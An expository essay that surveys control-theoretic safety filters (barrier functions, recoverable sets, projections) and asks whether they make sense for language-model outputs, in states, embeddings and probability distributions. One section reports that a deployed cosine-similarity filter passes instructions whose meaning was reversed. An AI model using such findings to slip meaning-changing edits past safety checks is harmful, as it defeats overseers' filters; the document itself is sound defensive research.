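# Does a safe region of language-model outputs make geometric sense?

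## Safe sets, barriers and projections in control theory

Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as cars, aircraft, chemical plants and walking robots. To keep a system safe, an engineer describes the situations it must stay out of, works out which situations still allow it to avoid them, and adds a device that corrects any command that would put it where it no longer could. In geometric terms, situations are points in a space, the safe ones form a region of that space, and a correction replaces a command with the nearest acceptable one.

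Since 2024, researchers have applied this description to large language models. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) describes a filter of this kind for language-model agents that drive simulated cars or spend money. Other groups apply similar conditions to the choice of each next word, or to the numbers inside the network. Whether a safe region of outputs makes sense depends on what the mathematics assumes, so this section starts with the engineering case.

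### States, inputs and dynamics

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the state of a system as a collection of variables sufficient to predict the system's behaviour. For a car heading straight at a wall, the distance d to the wall and the speed v are enough. The distance alone is not enough, because a car 30 m from a wall may be parked or about to hit it.

The control input u is what the controller can set at each moment. For the car, it is the braking deceleration, from 0 to 5 m/s². The dynamics are the rule that determines how the state x changes under a given input. In continuous time, the rule gives the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u). For the car, the distance decreases at rate v and the speed v decreases at rate u. In discrete time, the rule gives the next state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where k is the step number. The states that the system passes through form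 its trajectory.

### The constraint set and the recoverable set

The constraint set contains the states that are not themselves harmful. For the car, these are all states with d ≥ 0, whatever the speed. Some of these states still lead to a crash whatever the driver does. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s and 5 m/s². If the car is 30 m from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but it will reach the wall at 10 m/s even if the driver brakes as hard as possible. At 50 m it has 10 m to spare, so the driver can wait up to half a second before braking.

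The recoverable set contains the states from which some choice of inputs avoids harm forever. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ v²/10. At 30 m from the wall, the car is inside the set at 17 m/s and outside it at 18 m/s. Hsu and colleagues call the recoverable set the maximal safe set, and give the example of a drone that is outside it because, although it has not yet collided, it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In viability theory, the mathematics Jean-Pierre Aubin developed for systems that must stay within limits, the set is called the viability kernel. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the standard introduction to the subject, likewise separates an allowable set of states from a smaller safe set inside it, for cases where the actuators are too weak to keep the system in the allowable set from every state in it.

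The gap between the two sets depends on the state. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the recoverable set for a model car on a race track and found that its boundary moves away from the track's edges as the car speeds up. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the gap as the basic problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable.

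To find the recoverable set, one works backwards from failure. Every state x first receives a margin l(x), negative if the state is a failure; for the car the margin can be the distance d. The computation then replaces each state's value by the smaller of two numbers, its own margin and the best value that some input can reach in one step, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is a function V with

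V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

and the states with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the recoverable set. The usual method stores V on a grid, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. For larger systems engineers train neural networks to approximate V, and a filter built on such an approximation has no guarantee by itself.

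### Forward invariance and safety filters

A set is forward invariant if a trajectory that starts inside it never leaves it. This depends on both the set and the controller. For example, the region d ≥ v²/10 is forward invariant for a car that brakes fully whenever it reaches the region's edge, but not for a car that never brakes. Control theorists call a set control-invariant if at least one controller makes it forward invariant. A safe set, in the strict sense, is a control-invariant set that lies within the constraint set, and the recoverable set is the largest such set.

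It is usually easy to find a safe set. For example, a robot that stands still among stationary obstacles will never hit one, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return such a robot. It is harder to find a safe set large enough to be useful.

Invariance means that every state in the set has an input that leads to another state in the set, so a controller can keep the system there indefinitely by checking one step at a time. A safety filter does this by passing a proposed action if it keeps the system in the set and replacing it otherwise. Hsu and colleagues show that knowing the full recoverable set would allow a least restrictive filter, one that overrides only actions that would take the system out of the set immediately. Such a filter acts late, letting the car run at 20 m/s up to the 40 m mark and then braking fully. If the driver keeps pressing the accelerator, control can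 switch back and forth between driver and filter.

### The barrier condition

Barrier functions make the intervention gradual. A barrier function is a score h, non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, whose permitted rate of fall shrinks as it nears zero. In continuous time the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, with κ a positive constant. The score can then fall no faster than the curve h(0)·e^(−κt), which approaches zero and never crosses it. For other choices of α the argument looks at the boundary. There h = 0, so the permitted rate of fall is zero and the trajectory cannot pass through. This is the criterion that the mathematician Nagumo found in the 1940s: a set with a suitably smooth boundary is invariant exactly when the score does not decrease at any point of that boundary.

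A good score for the car is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/10. Its rate of change is −v(1 − u/5), so full braking (u = 5 m/s²) holds it constant. With κ = 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes u ≥ 5(1 − h/v). For a car doing 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking until the car is 60 m from the wall. It requires a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, 3.75 at 45 m, and the full 5 at 40 m. At 30 m the required deceleration is 7.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can supply.

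Earlier versions of the method did not let the score fall at all. Under that rule the car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall, because any milder braking reduces h. Ames and colleagues present the term −α(h) as the fix for this excessive caution. They also describe a general way to build a score like the one used here, by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, simulating it from the present state, and taking the smallest margin along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is distance, the result is d − v²/10.

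For systems that move in steps, the condition compares two successive scores:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ γ·h(xₖ), with γ between 0 and 1.

If the score starts at 10 and γ is 0.8, it must be at least 8 after one step, 6.4 after two and 5.12 after three. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) that the score can decay only as fast as γᵏh(x₀), which never becomes negative. If γ is 0, the next state only has to be in the set, and if γ is 1, the score may never drop. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes the factor as 1 − γ instead, so a small γ there means a slow approach to the boundary.

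### What the proofs assume

The engineer has to know the dynamics, because the condition depends on the score that each input would lead to. On an icy road that cuts the maximum deceleration to 2 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 100 m. The car at 50 m then can't stop in time, even though its score calculated for a dry road is still a safe 10.

In continuous time, the score must also be smooth, and its slope must not be zero at the boundary. Suppose a point moves left along a line at speed 1, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the score is h = x³. The score changes at the rate −3x², which equals −α(h) if α(h) = 3h^(2/3), so the barrier condition holds at every safe position. The point still leaves the safe set at x = 0, because the slope of x³ is zero there. The theorem in Ames and colleagues excludes such cases and also assumes that the controller's response has no sudden jumps as the state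 changes.

Every safe state must have at least one permitted input within the limits of the actuators. This is the main assumption, and an obvious score can fail it. If the engineer uses the plain distance d as the score, again with κ = 1 per second, the condition is that the speed in metres per second not exceed the distance in metres. Braking does not appear in this condition, because it changes the speed at once and the distance only later. A car at 30 m doing 20 m/s meets the condition. Under full braking it continues to meet it until about 16 m from the wall, where its speed is also about 16 m/s, and beyond that point no input satisfies the condition. The car therefore passes the check for about 14 m, even though it was already too close to stop before the wall. Distance measures only whether the state is in the constraint set, and a valid barrier function must also account for what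 the system can still do.

Noise weakens the guarantee further. If the disturbances are bounded, an engineer can require the condition to hold for the worst of them. If they are unbounded, as with Gaussian noise, Cosner and colleagues note that a system will leave any bounded set with probability 1 over an infinite time, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs. Engineers can still bound the probability of leaving within K steps. In a simple case, where the score cannot exceed M and its expected value meets the discrete condition at each step, that probability is at most 1 − (h(x₀)/M)·γᴷ. Starting from the highest possible score with γ = 0.99, the bound is 1% for one step and 63% for a hundred. These are upper bounds, so the true risk may be much lower.

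A working filter also needs things that the theorems assume. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

Applying a barrier function is routine when the assumptions hold. Finding one is hard, and according to Wang and colleagues there is no universal formula, but this is not because the barrier condition is too narrow. Ames and colleagues prove a converse: if any controller keeps the system inside a closed and bounded set, and the set has a smooth score whose slope is nonzero at the boundary, then that score is a barrier function.

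### Convex sets and projection

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring does not. A half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, is convex. So is a polytope, a flat-faced region formed by intersecting half-spaces.

Projection replaces a point outside a set with the nearest point in the set. If the set is convex and closed (it includes its boundary), and distance is ordinary straight-line distance, there is exactly one nearest point. To see why there can't be two, suppose that two different points p and q of the set were both at the smallest distance r from the outside point. Their midpoint is in the set by convexity, and by Pythagoras its squared distance from the outside point is r² − |p − q|²/4. This is less than r², which contradicts the assumption that r was the smallest distance.

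The argument fails for a ring, because the midpoint may fall in the hole. If the ring lies between concentric circles of radius 1 and 2, every point of the inner circle is equally near the centre, so the centre has no unique projection. Other points close to the centre do have one, but it is unstable. A point slightly to the left of the centre projects to the left edge of the hole and a point slightly to the right projects to the right edge, so a tiny change in the proposal can move the corrected point by two units. Uniqueness also depends on how distance is measured. If the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps, even a half-plane can have a whole segment of nearest points.

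Control theory does not require safe sets to be convex, since neither forward invariance nor the barrier condition involves convexity. Non-convex safe sets arise in ordinary problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from convex polytopes of allowed states and notes that cutting obstacles out of them leaves a non-convex region. The correction is easy to compute when the set of inputs permitted at the current state is convex, even if the set of safe states is not.

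For many machines, the input enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. By the chain rule, the rate of change of the score h is the gradient of h multiplied by this expression. At a given moment the state is fixed, so the gradient, f(x) and g(x) are constants, and the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. Its solutions form a half-space, however curved the boundary of the safe set is.

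Suppose a robot can move in any direction on a floor with a round pillar of radius 1 m. The set of safe positions has a hole where the pillar stands, so it is not convex. If the score h is the squared distance from the pillar's centre minus 1, a robot 2 m east of the centre has h = 3. With κ = 1, the condition allows it to approach the pillar at no more than 0.75 m/s. The permitted velocities form a half-plane in the space of velocities, and the filter projects the requested velocity onto it. This projection is the smallest correction that meets the condition. Ames and colleagues write it as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. With a single constraint and no limit on the inputs, the solution has an explicit formula.

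In discrete time this convenience usually disappears. Let the same robot choose a displacement once per second, with γ = 0.5. It may stand still or jump 4 m west, which lands it on the far side of the pillar with the score again at 3. The average of these two inputs, a 2 m jump west, lands it at the pillar's centre. The set of permitted inputs now has a hole, and a proposal to jump to the centre has no unique nearest correction. The 4 m jump also passes through the pillar, and both Hsu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues warn that a discrete model can miss what happens between steps. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, found that the quadratic program becomes a general nonlinear one, and *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) notes that the correction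 can be non-convex even for linear dynamics. Cosner and colleagues report that many papers avoid this problem by assuming that the next score is a concave function of the input, which makes the set of permitted inputs convex.

Engineers can also restore convexity by giving up part of the safe set. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, suggest convex approximations that lie inside the true set. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, do something similar for a simulated drone in a maze. They cover the route with overlapping ellipsoidal cells and filter each proposed acceleration by approximating its projection onto an ellipse meant to keep the drone in its current cell. In one set of 1,296 flights, a poorly trained controller hit a wall 18 times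 without the filter and never with it, but fewer flights reached the goal with the filter. The filter corrected about two fifths of the proposals from even a well-trained controller, and many of those corrections may have been unnecessary, since a command outside the ellipse need not lead to a collision. In a test with gusts of wind, the drone left its cell on some flights even though every command had satisfied the ellipse constraint.

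When a controller's preferred action lies outside the safe set, projection replaces it with the closest action inside. Gros and colleagues show that this action can perform worse than another safe action further away. Whether keeping the change small also preserves the quality of the action depends on the task.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token in the text so far, called the prefix, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn, drawing at each position on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. From the final layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these numbers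 into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling procedure picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and the program appends it to the prefix. The cycle repeats until a special token ends it. A filter can act on the probabilities before a token is picked, or on the hidden states from which the model computes them. It can also wait for a longer stretch of text, as in the work of Pandya and colleagues, who treat a whole sequence of tokens as a single action. A hidden state is one of the many vectors that the model computes for a prefix, whereas a state in control theory must include everything that bears on what can happen next.

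## What counts as position, distance and time in generated text

### The text so far as a state

The best candidate for the state of a text generator is the prefix, meaning the text so far, because with fixed weights and sampling settings the probabilities of the next token depend only on the prefix. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) accordingly takes the set of all token sequences, of any length, as the state space and measures time in tokens. At each step the control input is either a token that someone adds to the text or nothing, in which case the model samples a token. The next state is the text with that token added.

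Text generation differs from the systems that engineers usually describe with differential equations. States and times are discrete, and the state grows at every step. The input and the system also take turns, whereas a car's brakes and its momentum act at the same time. Because the state always grows, a text generator never returns to an earlier one. Once a model has written a dangerous sentence, it can only add more text, unlike a driver who can reverse away from a wall.

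*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as a sliding window of fixed size. The window holds as many tokens as the model can read, which is its context length, and the oldest token drops out when a new one arrives. This is enough to predict the next token but not to judge harm, because a reader may remember a dangerous sentence long after it has left the window.

### Five spaces and their clocks

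Researchers have defined safe regions in several spaces besides the space of texts, and some methods use two spaces at once. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) defines its safe set by dividing texts into desirable and undesirable ones, but it measures distance between probability distributions. Its filter changes the probabilities of the next token while keeping them as close as possible to the original ones. The distance it minimizes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

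Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, treat the passage through a network's layers as time. In their model, each layer rescales the hidden states to lie on an ellipsoid, and the control input steers the vector at the first position. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) and *BarrierSteer* (2026) also define their safe regions in the space of a model's internal vectors.

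For conversations, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) turns the whole dialogue into an embedding, a vector that represents a text, and defines the safety margin as its distance from the unsafe region. *TRACE* (2026) describes NBF-LLM, a working filter by Hu and colleagues that learns a barrier function over such embeddings and screens each turn. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes rather than text. For a shopping agent, failure can mean a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living.

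| Space | What a point is | Clock | Control input | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | The text so far | Token | A token written into the text, or none | None in the definition; the number of changed words is a natural choice | Bhargava and colleagues |
| Token distributions | The probabilities of all possible next tokens | Token | The altered probabilities | KL divergence | Miyaoka and Inoue |
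| Hidden states | The vectors at one layer | Layer | The vector at the first position | Length of a path along the ellipsoid | Silvestre and colleagues |
| Conversation embeddings | A vector for the whole dialogue | Turn | The next message, which a filter may block | Distance to the unsafe region | *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness* |
| The outside world | Positions, speeds, bank balances | Agent's action | A string of tokens that the system carries out | Signed distance to failure, in metres or money | Pandya and colleagues |

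How much a guarantee covers depends on how time is measured. In the model of Silvestre and colleagues, time restarts with each new token, so a proof that the vectors stay in the safe region "for all time" covers only the production of one token. If each turn is one time step, a guarantee covers the end of each reply but not the text leading up to it.

Measuring time in tokens raises a different difficulty, because it requires judging every unfinished text. According to Soatto and colleagues, only complete sentences have a meaning, and a fragment has at most a provisional one. Miyaoka and Inoue note that their classifier, trained on whole texts, can judge "It is a nice day" but may misjudge "It is a".

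### No text lies halfway between two others

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, but there are no such segments between texts. Each token has a vector, but Soatto and colleagues point out that tokens cannot move continuously and that a mixture of tokens, such as "yes" and "no", is generally not a token.

A substitute can be built from distance alone. Let the distance d between two texts of equal length be the number of positions at which their words differ. A text z lies between x and y if

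d(x, z) + d(z, y) = d(x, y),

which means that a shortest series of one-word changes from x to y can pass through z. A set of texts is then convex, in this new sense, if it contains every text between any two of its members. The condition is strict. Two texts that differ in ten places have 1,024 texts between them, counting the two themselves, because each of the ten places can take either word. Most of the 1,024 will probably be gibberish, and somebody must decide whether gibberish is safe. A weaker condition is that the set be connected, so that one-word changes can lead from any safe text to any other without passing through a harmful one.

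Suppose a patient must take exactly one of two drugs, A and B. Taking both is poisonous, and taking neither leaves a dangerous illness untreated. "Take A, skip B" and "skip A, take B" are safe instructions. They differ in two words, and the two texts between them, "take A, take B" and "skip A, skip B", are both dangerous. If only the verbs may change, one at a time, every route between the two safe instructions passes through a dangerous one, so the safe set is neither convex nor connected.

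Now code each instruction as a point (a, b) in the plane, with a = 1 if the patient takes A and b = 1 if the patient takes B. The safe instructions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dangerous ones (0, 0) and (1, 1). The strip

0.5 ≤ a + b ≤ 1.5

is convex, contains both safe points and excludes both dangerous ones. Yet the same four instructions can also be placed on a line so that each differs from the one before it by a single word: skip both, take only B, take both, take only A. Safe and dangerous instructions then alternate, and no interval contains the two safe ones without a dangerous one. Even the choice of edit matters. If exchanging the names of the drugs counts as one edit, "take A, skip B" becomes "take B, skip A" in a single step, and the safe instructions are neighbours.

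Whether the safe texts form a convex region therefore depends on how the texts are coded, not on safety itself. Any finite list of texts with known labels has a trivial convex coding, which assigns 1 to the safe texts and 0 to the harmful ones, but constructing it requires already knowing which texts are safe. A useful coding must be derived from something other than the labels, and it must also keep safe texts together when nobody has labelled them yet. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's hidden states provide such a coding.

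A convex coding does not by itself make projection work, either. If the model proposes "take A, take B", at (1, 1), the nearest point of the strip is (0.75, 0.75). No instruction has that code, and the nearest instruction is the dangerous proposal itself, at (1, 1). Shrinking the strip to the line a + b = 1 moves the corrected point to (0.5, 0.5), which is equally far from all four instructions. A filter that works on codes must still convert the corrected point back to words, and the region's convexity does not guarantee that this step will produce a safe instruction. *BarrierSteer* acknowledges a similar gap for hidden states, where a vector that its classifier labels safe can still lead to unsafe text because it must still pass through later layers and token selection.

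### Small edits and large changes of meaning

A car that moves ten centimetres towards a wall loses ten centimetres of margin. Small moves change the margin only slightly, so a position well inside the safe set is surrounded by other safe positions. If texts behaved the same way, a filter could accept any text close enough to one already known to be safe.

Counting changed words does not give such a distance. "Withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" have opposite effects but differ by only one word. A sentence can also be completely reworded without changing its meaning. Embeddings are meant to do better because they are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Programs usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

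In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a filter that relied on this measure in a working system. The filter was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, and it flagged any rewrite whose cosine with the original fell below 0.60. One test changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the cosine was 0.9608. The filter caught none of the 56 edits that broke the meaning, all of which scored above 0.83, and passed all 15 faithful rewrites.

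The reason lies partly in how people write. In Frias's test sets, a typical reversal kept most of the original's words, while a faithful full rewrite kept very few. In all 180 comparisons, across nine configurations of embedding models, rewriting an instruction moved its vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal proportions of words with the original, reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best configurations then ranked a random reversal as less similar to the original than a random paraphrase 79 to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the best cut-off depended on how many words the two texts shared, so no single radius around a safe text worked for both close and distant rewordings. The test sets were small and consisted of short instructions from one project, but the deployed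 filter failed completely.

Other work suggests that negating a sentence changes embedding distance about as much as a moderate change of meaning does. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, added a negated version of the first sentence, and checked whether the second sentence or the negation lay closer to the first. The second sentence was closer in 77% of the pairs rated nearly equivalent and in about half of those rated roughly equivalent. In a more extreme example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ only by the words "very well" have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

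A paraphrase can also lie relatively far from the original text despite keeping its meaning. *PSF-Med* (2026) compares medical questions with paraphrases that keep their clinical meaning, and finds that those using negation are further away, on average, than any other type. A filter that relied on distance would tend to reject these harmless rewordings and accept dangerous reversals of meaning.

The vectors may still contain this information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), on models that match images to captions, reports that adding "not" shifts a text's vector by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The ordinary similarity score captures that shift poorly. Cao improved negation recognition by giving some coordinates more weight, without retraining the embedding model. A boundary placed across the right direction may therefore separate texts that a ball around a safe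 example cannot.

Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, even if they share no words. If the points of the space are meanings instead of sentences, all paraphrases of a sentence become one point, and the distance between them is zero. The difficulty is then in training the classifier, which has to learn the classes from human judgments. Annotators can give the same sentence contrary meanings, and if half of them call it toxic, the boundary of the toxic region is in doubt.

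### One text, different readers

Now suppose one patient must take only A and another must take only B. "Take A, skip B" is safe for the first and dangerous for the second. A text is either in a set or not, so no set of texts can be right for both patients, whatever its shape. Keeping only the texts that are safe for both doesn't help, because none of the four instructions is.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, builds on this kind of case. It defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users.

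*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an answer's safety rating depends on the user. The researchers collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, once without and once with a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with several financial or medical problems at once, the profile lowered the rating of the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, ratings stayed the same or rose slightly.

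Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found the same pattern in real use. People in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories, and a language model rated the risk of 5,657 health conversations with and without a profile drawn from each user's earlier conversations. In every country, about a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it. Only 6 to 10% of those first rated high-risk became low-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, with the high-risk share rising from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%. Exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can injure someone who has had surgery or an eating disorder.

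These risk ratings came from a model, and neither team observed what happened to the users. The donated conversations in this comparison were also already riskier than average. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its existence hardly depends on these ratings, because medicines and diets do not suit everyone.

### Adding the missing facts to the state

The standard fix is to add the missing information to the state. A car's distance from the wall was not enough to tell whether it could stop, so the engineer added its speed. For text, the missing information is the conversation history, the reader's circumstances and the reason someone wants the answer. "Yes, that's fine" is harmless if the earlier question was about taking a pill with water, but may be fatal if it was about taking the pill with alcohol. History is the easiest to add because the prefix already contains it.

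If c stands for the reader's circumstances, a state becomes a pair (x, c) of text and circumstances, and the safe region is a set of such pairs. Each reader's slice of that region consists of the texts x that are safe given c. The first patient's slice contains only "take A, skip B", and the second patient's only "skip A, take B". A filter that is given c can work within the right slice, and the geometry of safe sets applies as before. In a related approach, Pandya and colleagues encode an agent's recent observations and actions as its state and judge safety by what happens in the world.

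The drawback is that the safe region is no longer a region of outputs. Nobody can certify a text as safe in advance without specifying the reader and the situation, and a filter that has only the text cannot check whether that text is inside the region.

The facts may also be unavailable. Pandya and colleagues note that one internal state of an agent can correspond to several real states of the world, and that a cautious filter should then accept the internal state only if none of those real states is a failure. If the filter has no information about which of the two patients is reading, this rule forbids all four instructions. It still allows a question about which patient it is, provided that the delay does no harm. Users do not always volunteer what matters, and what they disclose may not be enough. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing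 either facts that users said they would mention or facts that professionals considered most relevant. The answers improved, but the gap between the two ratings did not fully close.

In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the decisive fact, either in the same conversation or in an earlier one. ChatGPT used such facts to adjust its tone and content but didn't add the warnings they called for. A filter with access to the history could prevent some of this harm, but it would have to read and keep more personal information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire after a time or remain under the user's control.

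The system cannot control some changes of circumstance. If the first patient forwards "take A, skip B" to the second, the pair of text and reader leaves the safe region, even though the text is unchanged and the model has done nothing.

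## Safe sets of probability distributions over texts

A model that writes "take A, skip B" half of the time and "skip A, take B" the other half has a probability distribution over texts. Any two different distributions have others between them, even though no text lies halfway between these two instructions. If "safe" means that the average harm stays below a limit, the safe distributions form a convex set, regardless of how harmful each individual text is.

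### Why a limit on average harm is convex

For a given prompt, a model assigns a probability p(x) to every text x that it could write. Suppose that each text also has a harm score h(x), for example 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The expected harm is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all texts. Because the scores are fixed numbers, this sum is linear in the probabilities, and the condition

Σ p(x)h(x) ≤ ε

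defines a half-space. Several such conditions, one for each kind of harm, define a polytope if texts have a maximum length, since there are then only finitely many of them.

If one model has an expected harm of 1% and another 3%, a system that sends 70% of its requests to the first and 30% to the second has an expected harm of 1.6%. A mixture of two models that meet the limit therefore meets it too. For this to hold, the system has to choose one model before the first word and use it for the whole text. If it tossed a coin between the models at each verb instead, it would write "take A, take B" a quarter of the time.

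This argument makes no assumption about which texts are harmful, so it holds even in the two-drug example, where the safe texts were not connected. But the set contains probability distributions over texts, so a single answer is neither inside nor outside it. The space of these distributions has a dimension for every possible text.

### The nearest permitted distribution

The usual measure of distance for this projection is the KL divergence. For a new distribution q and the original p, it is

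D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It becomes very large if q often produces texts that p almost never produces, so a small divergence keeps the new model close to the original's fluent writing.

The projection is the q that minimises D(q‖p) while keeping the expected harm at or below ε and the probabilities adding up to one. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the harm limit and ν for the total, setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives

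log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 + λh(x) + ν = 0,

and therefore

q(x) = p(x)·e^(−λh(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the original model already meets the limit, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise λ takes the value that brings the expected harm down to exactly ε. There is only one solution, because the divergence is strictly convex in q.

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third is harmful. For ε = 0.02, the factor e^(−λ) is about 0.18.

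| Answer | Original | KL projection, ε = 0.02 | Straight-line projection, ε = 0.02 | KL projection, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, harmless | 0.6 | 0.653 | 0.64 | 0.667 |
| Second, harmless | 0.3 | 0.327 | 0.34 | 0.333 |
| Third, harmful | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The KL projection keeps the first answer twice as likely as the second. The straight-line projection adds the same amount of probability to both. That would be a bad rule for real texts, because nearly all possible strings are gibberish and would receive most of the probability taken from harmful answers.

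With ε = 0, the KL projection removes the harmful answer and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The result is the model's distribution over answers, conditioned on the answer being harmless.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses the same projection for conditions that fix averages exactly. In its example, every text must be about sport and half must mention a female character. The paper also states a Pythagorean identity, D(c‖p) = D(c‖q) + D(q‖p), for any other distribution c that meets the conditions. In the table, the straight-line solution's divergence from the original is 0.0517, the sum of the KL projection's 0.0513 and the 0.0004 that separates the two solutions.

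Gros and colleagues showed that in control, the safe action nearest to the preferred one is not always the best safe action. For distributions, the two can coincide. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) considers a model trained to maximise expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, subject to safety limits. Apart from a constant, that objective equals −β times the divergence from the model that would be best without the limits. The best safe model is therefore the KL projection of the best unconstrained model onto the safe set, and the paper derives it directly from the reward-trained model. This result depends on the objective penalising divergence and does not hold for an arbitrary measure of quality.

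When harm is rare, a program can sample from the projected distribution by rejection. It drafts a whole answer, keeps it if it is harmless, and keeps a harmful one with probability e^(−λ). In the example it discards about 8% of drafts. The user sees nothing until a draft is complete, and the number of drafts needed rises steeply when most are harmful. If an attacker's prompt makes 99% of them harmful and ε is zero, the program needs a hundred drafts per answer on average. Khalifa and colleagues avoid repeated drafting by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 to approximate the target distribution.

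### Averages over a policy's behaviour

A distribution over texts has too many coordinates to write down. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a short list of averages instead. They study constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions to earn reward while keeping its expected total costs within limits. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* applies this framework to text by treating the prefix as the state, the next token as the action and the language model as the policy.

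Each step has a vector of features, and a policy's feature average f(π) is the expected total of these vectors over a whole run, with later steps counting for less. Lindner and colleagues assume that each cost is linear in the features. A limit on expected cost then becomes

φ·f(π) ≤ ξ,

where φ holds the weights of the features and ξ is the limit. This is a half-space in the space of feature averages, and several limits together define a polyhedron, a flat-faced region that may be unbounded.

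The argument also shows how to learn a safe region from examples. If several demonstrated policies are safe, every policy whose feature average is a weighted average of theirs is safe too. In a driving simulation, demonstrations of cars turning left and right can supply constraints for a car that has to go straight. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger region is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

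The guarantee depends on the choice of features. In the two-drug example, let the features of an instruction be its coordinates a and b. A policy that gives each of the two safe instructions half the time has the feature average (0.5, 0.5). A policy that gives "take A, take B" half the time and "skip A, skip B" half the time has the same average, although every instruction it gives is dangerous. The average fails to distinguish them because the harm, 1 − a − b + 2ab, is not linear in a and b. Adding the product ab as a third feature solves the problem, because the safe policy's average becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the dangerous one's becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

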